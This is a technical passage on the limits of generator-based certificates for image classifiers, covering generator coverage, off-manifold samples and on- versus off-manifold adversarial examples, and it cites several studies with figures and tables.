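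Distillation trains a fast "student" model to imitate a slow "teacher". It is attractive for verification because the student might need only 4 passes through a network where the teacher needs 50, which makes proofs about it easier. But the student may lose part of the teacher's range. Wang, Wu and colleagues measured this loss using text prompts and an automatic judge in *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026). If a model satisfies a prompt with probability q on each attempt, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k.

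Suppose a student succeeds on 90% of attempts at half the prompts and never at the others, while its teacher succeeds on 30% of attempts at every prompt. With one attempt per prompt, the student succeeds on 45% of prompts on average and the teacher on 30%, so an evaluation that draws one image per prompt would favor the student. With 20 attempts per prompt, the student satisfies half the prompts and the teacher nearly all of them.

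Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in practice. They compared five students with their teachers on four benchmarks, and every student beat its teacher when each model had one attempt. Within 256 attempts, the teacher overtook the student in 16 of the 20 comparisons. The four exceptions all came from one student, which had learned to follow the teacher's denoising path in fewer steps. In a controlled test with one teacher and one student design, a path-following method finished ahead of the teacher, while two methods with a GAN-style term in their objective led early and then fell behind. The benchmarks measure whether a model can satisfy a prompt, not whether it can match every real photograph, so a student that does well on them may still be unable to match some photographs.

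Guidance, a common way to make diffusion outputs follow a prompt more closely, also narrows their range. It replaces the model's prediction v(x | c) for prompt c with γv(x | c) + (1 − γ)v(x), where v(x) is the prediction without a prompt and γ is greater than 1. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) derive the resulting distribution exactly for a simplified model in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*. They find that guidance exaggerates the typical features of a class and draws outputs towards the one image the model makes from zero noise. They observe both effects in large image models and also prove a limit on the concentration. Each value of γ gives a different generator, so coverage measured at one value is not evidence for a certificate at another.

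### Regions trimmed for the verifier

Even with a perfect generator, a certificate can cover only a small share of inputs if the developer shrinks Z to make the proof feasible. Suppose Z is a box that limits each latent coordinate to between −2 and 2, and each coordinate is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Each coordinate falls in that range 95% of the time, but 100 coordinates all do so in only about 1% of draws. With five coordinates, as in the road benchmark, all of them do so in 79% of draws.

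Images from outside the box may resemble images from inside it, so the certificate may miss less than 99% of what the generator can produce. Published quality scores are not enough to determine how much it misses, because they are computed on samples from the full latent distribution. The developer would have to compute them on samples from Z alone.

### What has improved

Newer generators come closer to the real data. Vashist and colleagues averaged the feature-space distance from each real ImageNet image to the nearest of 100,000 generated images. This average relates more directly to the coverage premise than FID does. Lower is better in the last two columns.

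| Generator | Type | Steps | FID | Average distance from real to generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | GAN | 1 | 6.67 | 70.67 |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 1 | 2.09 | 62.56 |
| DiT-XL/2 | diffusion | 250 | 1.92 | 53.91 |
| SiT-XL/2 with REPA | flow | 250 | 1.03 | 52.25 |
| pMF-H/16 | one-step | 1 | 1.97 | 53.76 |
| JiT-H trained to lower FID | one-step | 1 | 0.39 | 54.45 |

StyleGAN-XL and DiT-XL/2 have nearly the same FID, but DiT-XL/2, the diffusion model, covers the data much better. pMF-H/16 matches DiT-XL/2 in one step instead of 250, which is encouraging for verification, although its 956 million parameters are still very large for a verifier. Developers trained the model in the last row on FID itself, and its FID is a fifth of DiT-XL/2's, but its coverage is slightly worse.

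None of these distances can serve as ε, because they are averages and are measured in feature space instead of pixel space. Vashist and colleagues also looked at individual images and found real photographs that four quite different generators all covered poorly.

Memorisation makes a generated set smaller than it looks, because a whole region of latent vectors may map to one memorised image. A certificate for that region then covers little more than that image. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) reports that 16,605 of 50,000 samples were copies in an experiment with deliberately duplicated training images. The copying showed up in FID, which was 26.46 against 3.90 for a control model. Removing near-duplicates from the training data helps, and *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) reports a fivefold drop in suspected copies. *The Null Is the Hard Part*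 (2026) reports that the memorisation remaining in Stable Diffusion is mostly similarity of layout, and that only 5 of 61 images known to be memorised had a very close copy among the samples.

### Whether a rare omission matters

For average error, a generator that misses only rare inputs is good enough. If the other premises hold and the generator misses one real input in 10,000, f is wrong on at most 0.01% of inputs, which could be acceptable in many applications.

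The reply fails for a claim about every input, because a single error refutes such a claim. Under the same premises, f makes no errors on covered inputs, so all its errors fall on uncovered ones. These errors are likely to be of the same kind, because a case with few examples is hard for the generator to learn, and also hard for f if it was trained on similar data. Suppose one road image in 10,000 shows an overturned lorry and f misses every one. The average error is tiny, but a car that meets an overturned lorry gets a wrong answer in every frame, so checking more frames doesn't help.

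The missing part need not be rare. *Rethinking Generative Mode Coverage* (Zhong, Mo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which 90% of the data lie around 0 on a number line and 5% each around −10 and 10. A generator that matches only the central group is within a total variation distance of 0.1 of the data, yet it produces values from the outer groups, which make up a tenth of the data, only about once in a billion draws.

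If this generator returns its latent number unchanged, a region from −4 to 4 misses both outer groups, while a region from −14 to 14 contains nearly all of both. A wider Z can therefore sometimes restore coverage. This is much less reliable with a trained network, because training rarely samples latent vectors that far from the centre.

Zhong and colleagues propose a stricter standard, which requires the generator's probability density to be at least a fixed fraction of the real density at every point. To meet it, they train several generators in turn, each time doubling the weight of the data that the latest generator covered poorly. A verifier could then prove one certificate for each generator, and together the certificates would cover the combined set.

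Their guarantee assumes that each generator comes within a moderate total variation distance of its weighted data, and they say most existing models easily meet this condition. Arjovsky and Bottou's argument implies that an ordinary image generator with a small latent space does not, because its distance from real photographs is practically 1. The theorem therefore does not apply to such generators, though the method may still improve coverage in practice. Reweighting also cannot add cases that are missing from the data.

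## Generated inputs with no real counterpart

A generator trained on handwritten digits sometimes draws a shape halfway between a 0 and a 6, which has no true label. Such a shape is an off-manifold sample, meaning a generator output that corresponds to no possible real input. The name refers to the data manifold, the thin, curved set within the space of all possible inputs where researchers assume real inputs lie.

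Off-manifold samples are the opposite of coverage failures, which are real inputs that the generator misses. A generator can have both faults. Off-manifold samples also differ from adversarial examples made by adding faint noise to a photograph. The noisy photograph lies slightly off the data manifold, but it still has a clear true label, and the generator usually can't produce it.

Deciding which outputs have no real counterpart takes some judgement. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) defines them as outputs with zero or nearly zero density under the real distribution, but nobody knows that density for photographs. An output absent from the training data may still have a real counterpart, since it may combine familiar features in a new but possible way. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic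 Guidance* (2025) makes this point about outputs that lie between groups of training images.

### Why continuous generators bridge gaps

Khayatkhoei, Elgammal and Singh (2018), in *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks*, ask whether a picture of a bird can turn gradually into a picture of a cat without ever showing something that is neither. If it can't, real pictures form separate groups. This is a problem for generators because a generator is normally a continuous function, and a continuous function maps a connected set (one that is all in one piece) to a connected set.

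In one toy example, the only real values are −2 and 2, and the latent number lies between −1 and 1. A continuous generator must either miss one of the real values or also output every value between them. Training can make the generator so steep that it rarely produces the values in between, but a certificate covers rare outputs too.

The argument applies to any connected latent region Z, including a segment or a box. If Z contains only latent vectors for one group, the generated inputs don't have to cross a gap between groups. Restricting Z to one class may still leave several groups in Z, such as sevens with and without a crossbar.

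### How much of the output must be invalid

Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, calculate how often a generator must produce something invalid. They assume that:

- the latent vector comes from a standard normal distribution;
- the real data form two equally likely groups, a distance D apart;
- the generator produces both groups equally often;
- G never stretches distances by more than a factor L, so a latent step of length 1 changes the output by at most L.

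Let α be the share of outputs that fall on the real groups, so that each group gets α/2. Latent vectors for different groups must be at least D/L apart. One can therefore enlarge each group's latent set by almost D/2L in every direction without the two sets overlapping. A theorem about the normal distribution says that a set of probability α/2, enlarged in this way, has probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(α/2) + D/2L), where Φ is the normal distribution function. The two enlarged sets together cannot exceed probability 1, so

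α ≤ 2Φ(−D/2L).

This bound comes from a step in the proof, and the stated theorem is slightly looser. If a latent step of length 1 can cross at most half the gap between groups, at least 68% of the outputs are invalid. The minimum falls to 4% if the step can cross ten times the gap, and to 0.4% at a hundred times. With more groups, a larger share of outputs is invalid. In a test with nine groups in the plane, the valid share levelled off at around 80%, and with 25 groups far apart it came close to zero.

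A steep generator is therefore better, but steepness makes training unstable, so developers often limit L. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, trained generators on two well-separated bell curves. A GAN with L held to 1 reproduced only one of the curves. A variational autoencoder reproduced both, but also generated many values in between. They also prove that a generator needs an L of at least e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, to exactly match two equal bell curves of standard deviation 1 with centres 20 apart. GCert's penalty, which makes pictures change gradually as z moves, is likely to lower L. If the data have gaps, a lower L increases the share of invalid outputs.

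It is less clear whether real photographs have such gaps. In *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models*, Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues (2022) clustered images by features and found that a linear classifier could tell the clusters apart, with 93.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. This is weak evidence of gaps, because their clustering method divides even a single continuous cloud of points into cells with flat borders. Salmona and colleagues call the question open, and suggest that GANs may do well on faces because faces form one group.

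### Mixtures and diffusion models

One remedy is to use several generators, each for its own group. Khayatkhoei and colleagues train such a collection with a term that rewards generators for producing distinguishable outputs. Some generators still have to produce outputs in the gaps between groups if there are too few of them. With too many, several share a group and may cover it only partly, so the method also learns how often to use each generator and phases out the unnecessary ones. With a single generator, Z can instead consist of several separate boxes, if it is possible to determine which latent vectors belong to which group.

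Diffusion models do better on separated data. In experiments by Salmona and colleagues, a diffusion model produced both bell curves with few samples between them, even though its network was not very steep. The network runs many times in a row, so the whole process can be much steeper than any one step.

Diffusion models still generate inputs with no real counterpart. Aithal and colleagues trained one on images with three columns, where the first could contain a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon. No training image showed the same shape twice, but some generated images did. Another model, trained on 5,000 photographs of hands, generated hands with extra fingers. The exact rule for removing noise changes abruptly between separate groups of data, and the network learns a smoothed version of it. In a one-dimensional test, invalid outputs became rarer as the groups moved farther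 apart, whereas the bound for ordinary generators gets worse as that distance grows.

Verification may remove some of this advantage, because standard diffusion sampling adds fresh noise at every step and a proof is much easier if the only randomness is in the starting noise. Ashiq, Arora and colleagues (2026) compare a deterministic sampler with a random one in *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM*, using data made of several bell curves. They prove that the deterministic sampler can get stuck near the midpoint between two groups, even with the exact noise-removal rule, while the random sampler's noise helps it escape. Adding a few random steps lowered the error rate, but a verifier would have to treat that noise as extra latent inputs.

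*Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining reduced the rate of invalid outputs from 7.98% after the first round to 1.07% after the sixth. *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a correction during sampling significantly reduced such errors in a flow model trained on hands. Neither method guarantees that a given latent region contains no invalid outputs.

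*When and how can inexact generative models still sample from the data manifold?* (Chandramoorthy and de Clercq, 2025) shows that, for a wide class of models, very small learning errors move outputs along the data manifold rather than away from it. In an example with two crescent-shaped groups, this mostly held for large errors too. But the theorem assumes a generator that would be exact without those errors, and no continuous generator is exact for data with true gaps.

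### Latent vectors that training never visits

A generator can also fail in parts of Z that training rarely sampled. Suppose training draws 100 latent coordinates from a standard normal distribution. More than 99% of the resulting vectors have a length between 8 and 12. But a box that limits each coordinate to between −2 and 2 also contains its centre, at length 0, and its corners, at length 20. The verifier must include both, even though the generator was not directly trained on either.

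Segments have the same problem. The midpoint between two unrelated latent vectors has length about 7, and fewer than one in 100,000 draws is that short.

Latent points near the centre can also produce invalid outputs for another reason. Issenhuth and colleagues show that when the number of groups is at most one more than the number of latent dimensions, a nearly optimal generator gives each group a cone-shaped part of latent space. The borders between these cones all pass through the origin, and GANs with better samples tend towards this arrangement. Any box around the origin, however small, then contains points that generate invalid outputs.

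In planning problems, an output's validity is easy to check. In *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models*, Giacomarra, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) trained generators on paths through a two-dimensional space with obstacles. Every training path met the requirements, but only 11% of the GAN's paths and 9% of the diffusion model's did. The diffusion model had only six steps, to keep verification feasible, so a larger one might do better.

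### Effects on the proof

Off-manifold samples are surplus inputs, so they can cause false alarms but can't undermine what a successful proof establishes about valid outputs.

The malformed images can make the verifier's bounds too loose even if f gives the required answer on them. Bound propagation must compute ranges that contain every image from Z. G is steep where it crosses a gap, so a small latent box there produces a wide range of images. The verifier may then fail to certify any of the box, including its valid images, until it splits the box into smaller parts.

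A verdict on an image without a true label also has no clear meaning. Suppose f gives the required answer on 95% of outputs, and 9% of outputs are invalid, roughly the rate that Tanielian and colleagues measured for a digit GAN. For the same certified share, f's error rate on valid images could be anywhere from 0%, if all the failures are on invalid images, to about 5.5%, if none are.

### Inspecting counterexamples

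Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, propose dealing with this by looking at the counterexamples. Their generator produces variants of a source image, for example with more fog or blur. If verification fails, the developer examines the image on which f went wrong and attributes the failure to f if the image is realistic, or to the generator if it is malformed.

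If the verifier approximates the networks, one first has to rule out a third possibility, that the reported point violates the property only in the approximation. Wu and colleagues call such a counterexample spurious, and their algorithm tightens the approximation around it and tries again. This check can be automated by running the latent vector through G and f. Deciding whether an image is realistic usually takes a person, and some images will be hard to judge.

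Dismissing one counterexample doesn't show that f is robust, either, as the number-line example showed. The developer has to repair the generator or remove the part of Z that produced the counterexample, then run the verifier again, possibly many times.

The bigger weakness is that developers inspect images only after a failure, because a successful proof produces none. Suppose the fog generator returns the source image unchanged for every latent vector. If f labels that image correctly, the proof succeeds for a region of any size, and nothing in the result shows that the generator added no fog. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the generator's quality. A developer should therefore also look at a sample of images from Z after a success. This would expose the missing fog but could easily miss a rare fault.

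### Shrinking the latent region

Another response is to remove the latent vectors that produce invalid images. Tanielian and colleagues do this by rejecting outputs where G is steepest, because a generator tends to be steep where it crosses a gap. In their image tests, these outputs included images partway between a 0 and a 6 and shoes with unrealistic shapes. They used nearest neighbours in feature space to estimate precision, the share of outputs that are valid, and recall, the share of real images that the outputs cover.

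| Data | Outputs kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100% | 91.2% | 93.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 80% | 93.3% | 91.8% |
| Clothing | 100% | 86.3% | 88.2% |
| Clothing | 80% | 89.8% | 84.9% |

The method produces fewer invalid images but reduces coverage. For digits, the figures imply that it rejects 20 of every 100 outputs, and that only three or four of those 20 are invalid. For a certificate, the definition of Z would also have to include the rejection rule. Otherwise the verifier must still handle the rejected outputs.

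A simpler method keeps only latent vectors near the centre, a region that is easy to express as a box. Tanielian and colleagues found that this works well for ImageNet's parachutes, which form a single group, but that rejecting steep outputs works better for varied classes such as bubbles. This fits the geometry described above, because when a class has several groups, their borders meet at the centre.

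Whatever the method, the rule for shrinking Z should not depend on f's answers. A developer can remove latent vectors because their images are malformed, and the certificate will still cover f's errors on the realistic images that remain. But removing vectors because f fails on their images may exclude the images the certificate was meant to cover.

### Learning to produce valid outputs

*Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case* (Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) studies how much data it takes to train a generator that rarely produces invalid outputs. The learner receives real examples, all of them valid, and can also check whether a particular output is valid, for example by showing it to a person. Earlier work showed that a learner restricted to a fixed set of models may need a number of these checks that grows exponentially as the accuracy requirement tightens.

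Rittler and Chaudhuri prove that no questions are needed if the true distribution is itself one of the N candidate models. It is then enough to choose the model that gives the training data the highest likelihood. To get within total variation distance t of the real distribution and keep the invalid share below v, the number of examples must grow roughly as

log N / min(t², v).

With t = 0.1 and v = 0.0001, this is on the order of 10,000 · log N. Without the separate analysis of validity, the total variation distance itself would have to be as small as v, which takes about 100 million · log N.

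The condition on the candidates is hard to meet, since a continuous generator with a connected latent space cannot exactly match real data that have gaps. The proof also applies only to models with a probability density, which an ordinary GAN lacks because its outputs lie on a thin surface. When these conditions are not met, maximum likelihood training may still select a model that covers the data but also produces some nonsense.

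Even where the theorem applies, it bounds only the probability of an invalid output, which helps certify an error rate but is not enough for a deterministic certificate.

### Proving that the outputs are valid

Giacomarra and colleagues get a guarantee for every output by restricting the latent space. The user first writes the requirements as a formula, such as "always stay clear of the walls and eventually reach the goal". Their method, certified guidance, starts from a random latent vector and adjusts it until its path satisfies the formula with some margin. A verifier then tries to prove that every latent vector in a small box around it also gives a path that satisfies the formula. If it succeeds, the method enlarges the box slightly and the verifier tries again. The algorithm repeats this from up to 20 starting points for a GAN and keeps the boxes that don't overlap. New samples come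 only from these boxes, with the same relative probabilities as before.

Every path from the restricted generators met the requirements. With ordinary guidance, which adjusts each latent vector separately and without a guarantee, 72% to 100% of the GAN's paths met them, depending on the task. One round of verification took about 2 minutes for a GAN and 2 hours for a diffusion model, and the diffusion version could not handle the three-dimensional task.

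The same approach could select Z for a classifier's certificate by first proving that every output from Z is valid, then proving that f classifies them all correctly. But nobody has a formula for "looks like a real photograph". A second network could score realism, but the proof would then be only as reliable as that network. Even when a formula exists, it can be incomplete, since a path may avoid every wall and still require an impossible turn.

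Like any method that trims Z, this approach also reduces coverage. Giacomarra and colleagues note that their boxes contain only a small part of what the generator can produce.

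## Adversarial examples on and off the learned manifold

Even if a generator covers every real input in scope and never produces a malformed one, a certificate over its outputs rules out errors only on those outputs, and f may still fail on inputs very close to them. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) distinguishes adversarial examples that stay on the data manifold from those that leave it. Tilting a handwritten letter keeps the image on the manifold because the result is another possible letter, while adding a faint pattern to the blank paper around the letter takes the image off it.

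### Searching for errors in latent space

Let p(y | x) be the probability that an image x has true label y. For an image x with label y, an on-manifold adversarial example is a changed image x̃ on the manifold for which

f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′.

f gives the wrong answer although y is still the most probable true label. The second condition excludes a 5 that has turned into a 6, because the correct label has changed there.

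Nobody knows these probabilities for handwritten digits. Stutz and colleagues therefore trained a separate encoder and decoder for each class and relied on the decoder for fives to draw only fives. Each pair was a VAE-GAN, a variational autoencoder that also trains against a GAN's discriminator. To attack an image x, they encoded it as z and looked for the latent step ζ that solves

max L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), subject to |ζᵢ| ≤ η for every coordinate i.

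Here dec is the decoder, L is the training loss, which is high when f assigns y a low probability, and η is 0.3. The learned models had ten latent coordinates, and each also had to stay between −2 and 2. The search follows the gradient of the loss for up to 40 steps and stops when f's prediction changes.

The search is restricted to a box of latent vectors around z. If a verifier proves that f outputs y everywhere in that box, the search cannot succeed. A failed search is weaker evidence, because it may have missed an error.

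### Results on letters, digits, clothes and faces

The experiments used four datasets. FONTS, which Stutz and colleagues built, consists of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, each randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. Its manifold is known exactly, because a program generates every image from the letter, the font and six numbers for the transformation. The other three were EMNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CelebA (photographs of celebrities, which f labelled male or female). For these, the experiments used the VAE-GANs to approximate the true manifold.

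For comparison, they also ran an ordinary attack, which could change every pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. To see whether the resulting image x̃ had left the manifold, they looked for the closest image on it:

π(x̃) = dec(z̃), where z̃ minimises ‖dec(z) − x̃‖.

On FONTS, they searched for the closest image on the manifold by varying only the six transformation numbers, with the letter and font fixed. For 4,377 ordinary adversarial examples, that image was almost always the original test image. The distance to the manifold therefore nearly equalled the length of the whole change, so the change was almost perpendicular to the manifold. On EMNIST, they replaced the manifold with a flat surface through the test image and its 50 nearest neighbours, and got the same result for 3,837 examples.

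The measurements show that the attacks left the manifold, but the right angle is not very remarkable, because almost any change that ignores the manifold would leave it at a similar angle. The images have 784 pixels, while the surfaces have only 6 dimensions on FONTS and at most 50 on EMNIST. A change in a random direction would have, on average, under 1% of its squared length along the FONTS surface and at most about 6% along the EMNIST surface.

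Stutz and colleagues also give a reason to expect gradient-based attacks to leave the manifold. If training has made the loss nearly constant along the manifold around x, the gradient has almost no component in those directions, so it points almost perpendicular to the manifold.

Stutz and colleagues found on-manifold adversarial examples on all four datasets, though these were significantly harder to find. On FONTS, they were letters with a slightly different position or shape. On the learned manifolds, the attacks removed the tail from a handwritten 8 and the collar from a pullover. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that some of these images, including a misshapen A, were not strictly on the true manifold, and that most of those for CelebA were not very realistic. An image that doesn't look like a real face may have no true label, so the CelebA attacks are weak evidence of errors on real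 faces.

### Are these just ordinary mistakes?

Stutz and colleagues argue that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, the mistakes f makes on new inputs of the kind it was trained for. To test this, they trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images, five networks for each size. As the training set grew, the test error and the success rate of the latent search fell together. The link was clear on FONTS and EMNIST but weaker on Fashion-MNIST, which they attribute to inaccurate generators. The ordinary attack's success rate, however, hardly depended on the test error unless the networks had trained on adversarial examples.

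Test error can still be far from the error rate under a latent search, because test error counts mistakes on random inputs while the search looks for the worst input near each of them. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, trained an ordinary network that labelled 98.82% of handwritten test digits correctly, but only 10.74% after a latent search. Some of that drop may come from digits whose true label changed, since the search allowed latent steps as large as 1 and relied only on a class-specific generator to preserve the label. Even so, a high test score doesn't make a latent-space certificate redundant.

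Training on the images that the latent search finds can improve ordinary accuracy. Stutz and colleagues saw a large gain on FONTS, especially with few training images, but the gain shrank on EMNIST and nearly disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, as the manifold became harder to learn. Xiao and colleagues found that such training raised accuracy on ImageNet from 74.72% to 78.10% but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 91.80% to 78.93%.

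### Searches through diffusion models

In a diffusion model, the starting noise can serve as the latent vector. Zhou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*, searched over this noise to attack detectors that distinguish generated images from real photographs. They started with noise that produced images the detector correctly classified as generated. Keeping the prompt and the diffusion model fixed, they adjusted the noise until the detector classified the image as real. They continued until they had six such images for each of 1,000 prompts, so these numbers don't give a success rate. Many of the images took no more than about ten steps to find.

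No latent step can change the true label here, because everything the model makes is a generated image, whatever the noise. The model's outputs are also inputs that the detector has to handle in practice, so the usual doubts about the generator's fidelity do not apply if the safety claim concerns images from this one model. Adding the 6,000 images to the training data significantly improved the detectors on images from other generators, which is consistent with the link between on-manifold robustness and generalisation.

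Attacks on ordinary classifiers don't have this advantage. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches the latent space of a diffusion model's autoencoder, on the grounds that the decoder keeps the changes in line with natural images. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) asked people to rate real photographs and images from three other diffusion-based attacks on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to 2 (definitely real). Images from one attack, which moves along a low-dimensional manifold in a diffusion model's latent space, scored −1.16 on average, while real photographs in the same experiment scored 0.72. Images from the most convincing attack scored −0.52, against 0.59 for real photographs.

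An automatic measure of precision nevertheless counted 96% to 99.7% of the images from these attacks as valid. People rated whether a picture looked modified, not what it showed, so the low scores don't mean the true labels had changed. The attacked classifier had also been trained to resist small pixel changes, which may have forced the attacks to make more visible ones. Still, a generator's ability to produce an image is poor evidence that the image lies on the real manifold, and the problem that Stutz and colleagues had with faces persists with better generators.

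### Small changes that leave the manifold

A certificate over all of G(Z) does not prove the stability premise, so f may still fail after a tiny pixel change. Xiao and colleagues trained networks on pixel attacks, latent attacks or both, then tested each network against both attacks. They found that robustness to one kind of attack helped little against the other. The table gives the share of test images that each network labelled correctly under each attack.

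| Data | Trained on | No attack | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | ordinary images | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| Handwritten digits | pixel attacks | 98.73% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| Handwritten digits | latent attacks | 98.63% | 2.11% | 96.78% |
| Handwritten digits | both | 98.45% | 95.70% | 96.03% |
| ImageNet | ordinary images | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet | pixel attacks | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
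| ImageNet | latent attacks | 78.10% | 0.03% | 27.53% |
| ImageNet | both | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

None of these networks had a certificate, but the digit network trained on latent attacks comes closest to a classifier with a latent-space certificate. It withstood nearly all latent attacks but labelled only 2.11% of the digits correctly after a pixel attack. The pixel changes on digits could be as large as 0.3, which people can see. On ImageNet the limit was 4/255, and the latent-trained network still got almost everything wrong.

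Training on both attacks gave good results against both on digits, so the two aims are compatible. *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020) had already combined them, using ImageNet photographs projected onto the outputs of StyleGAN. Each projected image is an exact output of the generator, so the generator covers these images by construction, but its coverage of the original photographs remains an unproven assumption.

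Xiao and colleagues also searched for adversarial examples without a generator, allowing only pixel changes along the directions in which the training images of a class vary most. On CIFAR-10, changes along the top 500 directions reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 12%, compared with 22% for the 500 directions with the least variation. They conclude that on-manifold attacks are more powerful than off-manifold ones. This evidence is limited, because a flat space with 500 dimensions also contains many images that resemble no photograph. Changes along the top 500 directions may therefore have left the real manifold too.

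### Why the certificate cannot see these directions

The reason is easiest to see when all generated images lie in a linear subspace of the image space. A neuron in the first layer of f computes a weighted sum of the pixels. Its weight vector has one component in the subspace and one perpendicular to it, and the perpendicular component contributes zero for any generated image. Replacing that component with any other perpendicular vector would not change f(G(z)) for any z. The certificate would therefore stay valid, but f's outputs just off the subspace could change completely.

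Ordinary training doesn't fix this part of the weights either. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) show that when the training data lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, the part of the weights perpendicular to it keeps its random starting value. They prove that a small perpendicular change to an input can then flip the network's answer, and that the same change works for many inputs. If a fixed share of the d pixel directions is unused and a fixed share of the relevant neurons is active, the change needed for the training examples that the network separates least clearly grows only like a power of log d, while the length of a typical image grows like √d.

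The theorem covers two-layer networks in which only the first layer is trained, and it requires many more unused directions than neurons. Real images only roughly fit the assumption that the data do not vary in the unused directions. In CIFAR-10, 98 of the 3,072 directions account for 90% of the variation, and the other directions account for the remaining 10%. Melamed and colleagues also prove that smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights make the network more robust in the unused directions, so a developer can reduce the problem during training.

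Testing only changes at right angles to the manifold can badly overstate a classifier's stability. *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. The data fill a line segment of length 1 in the plane, every point on it has the same label, and the classifier labels them all correctly. The classifier's error region begins far above and below the data, except at n narrow dips where it comes within ε/2 of the segment.

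With ε = 0.1 and 20 dips, each 0.0025 wide, a perpendicular step of 0.1 reaches an error from only 5% of the points, but a slanted step of at most 0.1 reaches one from every point. An attacker could therefore succeed everywhere on the segment, even though a latent-space certificate for it would be valid and a perpendicular test would look reassuring.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a positive result for the case where perpendicular steps of up to ε cause no errors, except from a negligible set of points. The share of inputs with any error within ε is then at most the ordinary error rate plus the share with an on-manifold error within 2ε. A certificate over the whole manifold makes both terms zero. However, the result holds only for a smooth manifold and for ε below a limit that depends on the manifold's shape, and a typical generator's output surface has kinks. Proving stability against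 changes in every pixel direction is therefore safer for a trained generator.

Real classifiers can fail in many more dimensions than this example can. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) examined the sets of images that various classifiers assign to a class. A search starting from a random noise image reached a class's set in a shorter distance when that set had more dimensions, and distance from noise was a good proxy for distance from natural images. A certificate establishes that G(Z) lies inside the set for the right label, but the sets for wrong labels may still pass very close to G(Z).

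### Answering for the nearest generated image

Robustness on the manifold can be turned into robustness against all changes, but this requires a different classifier. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that every real image is an output g(z) of a smooth generator g, with z drawn from a standard normal distribution. For an image x, the in-distribution robustness r is the distance to the nearest generated image that the classifier f labels differently. The unconstrained robustness is the distance to the nearest image of any kind that f labels differently, so it can't be larger than r.

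They replace f with a new classifier f̃, which finds the generated image closest to its input and returns f's answer for that image:

f̃(x′) = f(g(z*)), where z* minimises ‖g(z) − x′‖.

The two classifiers agree on all generated images, and the unconstrained robustness of f̃ is at least r/2. To see why, suppose f̃ gives different answers on a generated image x and some other image x′. Let x* be the generated image closest to x′. Since x is also a generated image, x* is at most as far from x′ as x is. The triangle inequality then gives

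‖x − x*‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖ + ‖x′ − x*‖ ≤ 2‖x − x′‖.

But f(x) and f(x*) differ, so x and x* are at least r apart, and x′ must be at least r/2 from x.

This proof doesn't use the smoothness of g, which Fawzi and colleagues need for other results. It does require that x be an exact output of g and that f̃ always find the closest output. Most real photographs are not exact outputs of g, and finding the closest output is hard because a search in latent space may settle on one that is merely close. If x lies a distance ε from a generated image with in-distribution robustness r, the same argument guarantees only that f̃ is robust to changes smaller than r/2 − ε, and so guarantees nothing once ε reaches r/2.

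The theorem gives no robustness guarantee for the original f, because f̃ avoids f's errors off the manifold by never evaluating f on those images. Fawzi and colleagues measured in-distribution and unconstrained robustness for unmodified networks, as a percentage of a typical image's norm. For a strong CIFAR-10 network, the lower-quartile values were 0.59% in-distribution and 0.02% unconstrained, a factor of about 30. Training on pixel attacks reduced the factor to about 4. The largest network for photographs of house numbers had a factor of about 2.2, so the gap varies a lot between networks and tasks.

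If a certificate for a single class establishes that f outputs y on all of G(Z), and f̃ looks for the closest image only within G(Z), then f̃ outputs y for every input, including images that do not belong to class y. With a certified region for every class, f̃ returns the class whose generated set is closest to the input, and f no longer affects the answer. Defences that project inputs onto a generator's outputs therefore also have to consider each input's distance from those outputs.

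Fawzi and colleagues also prove a limit on latent-space robustness that applies to any classifier. If one generator produces all the classes and f assigns no single label to more than half of its outputs, then for at least 83% of randomly drawn latent vectors, a latent step of length 2 or less changes f's answer. For comparison, a typical latent vector with 100 coordinates has a length of about 10. A verifier can therefore certify a latent ball of radius 2 around at most 17% of these vectors, however good f is. The theorem also applies to the true labels of the generated images. If no class makes up more than half of the images, most balls of radius 2 contain images of another class, on which a correct classifier has to change its answer.

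## Latent moves that change the true label

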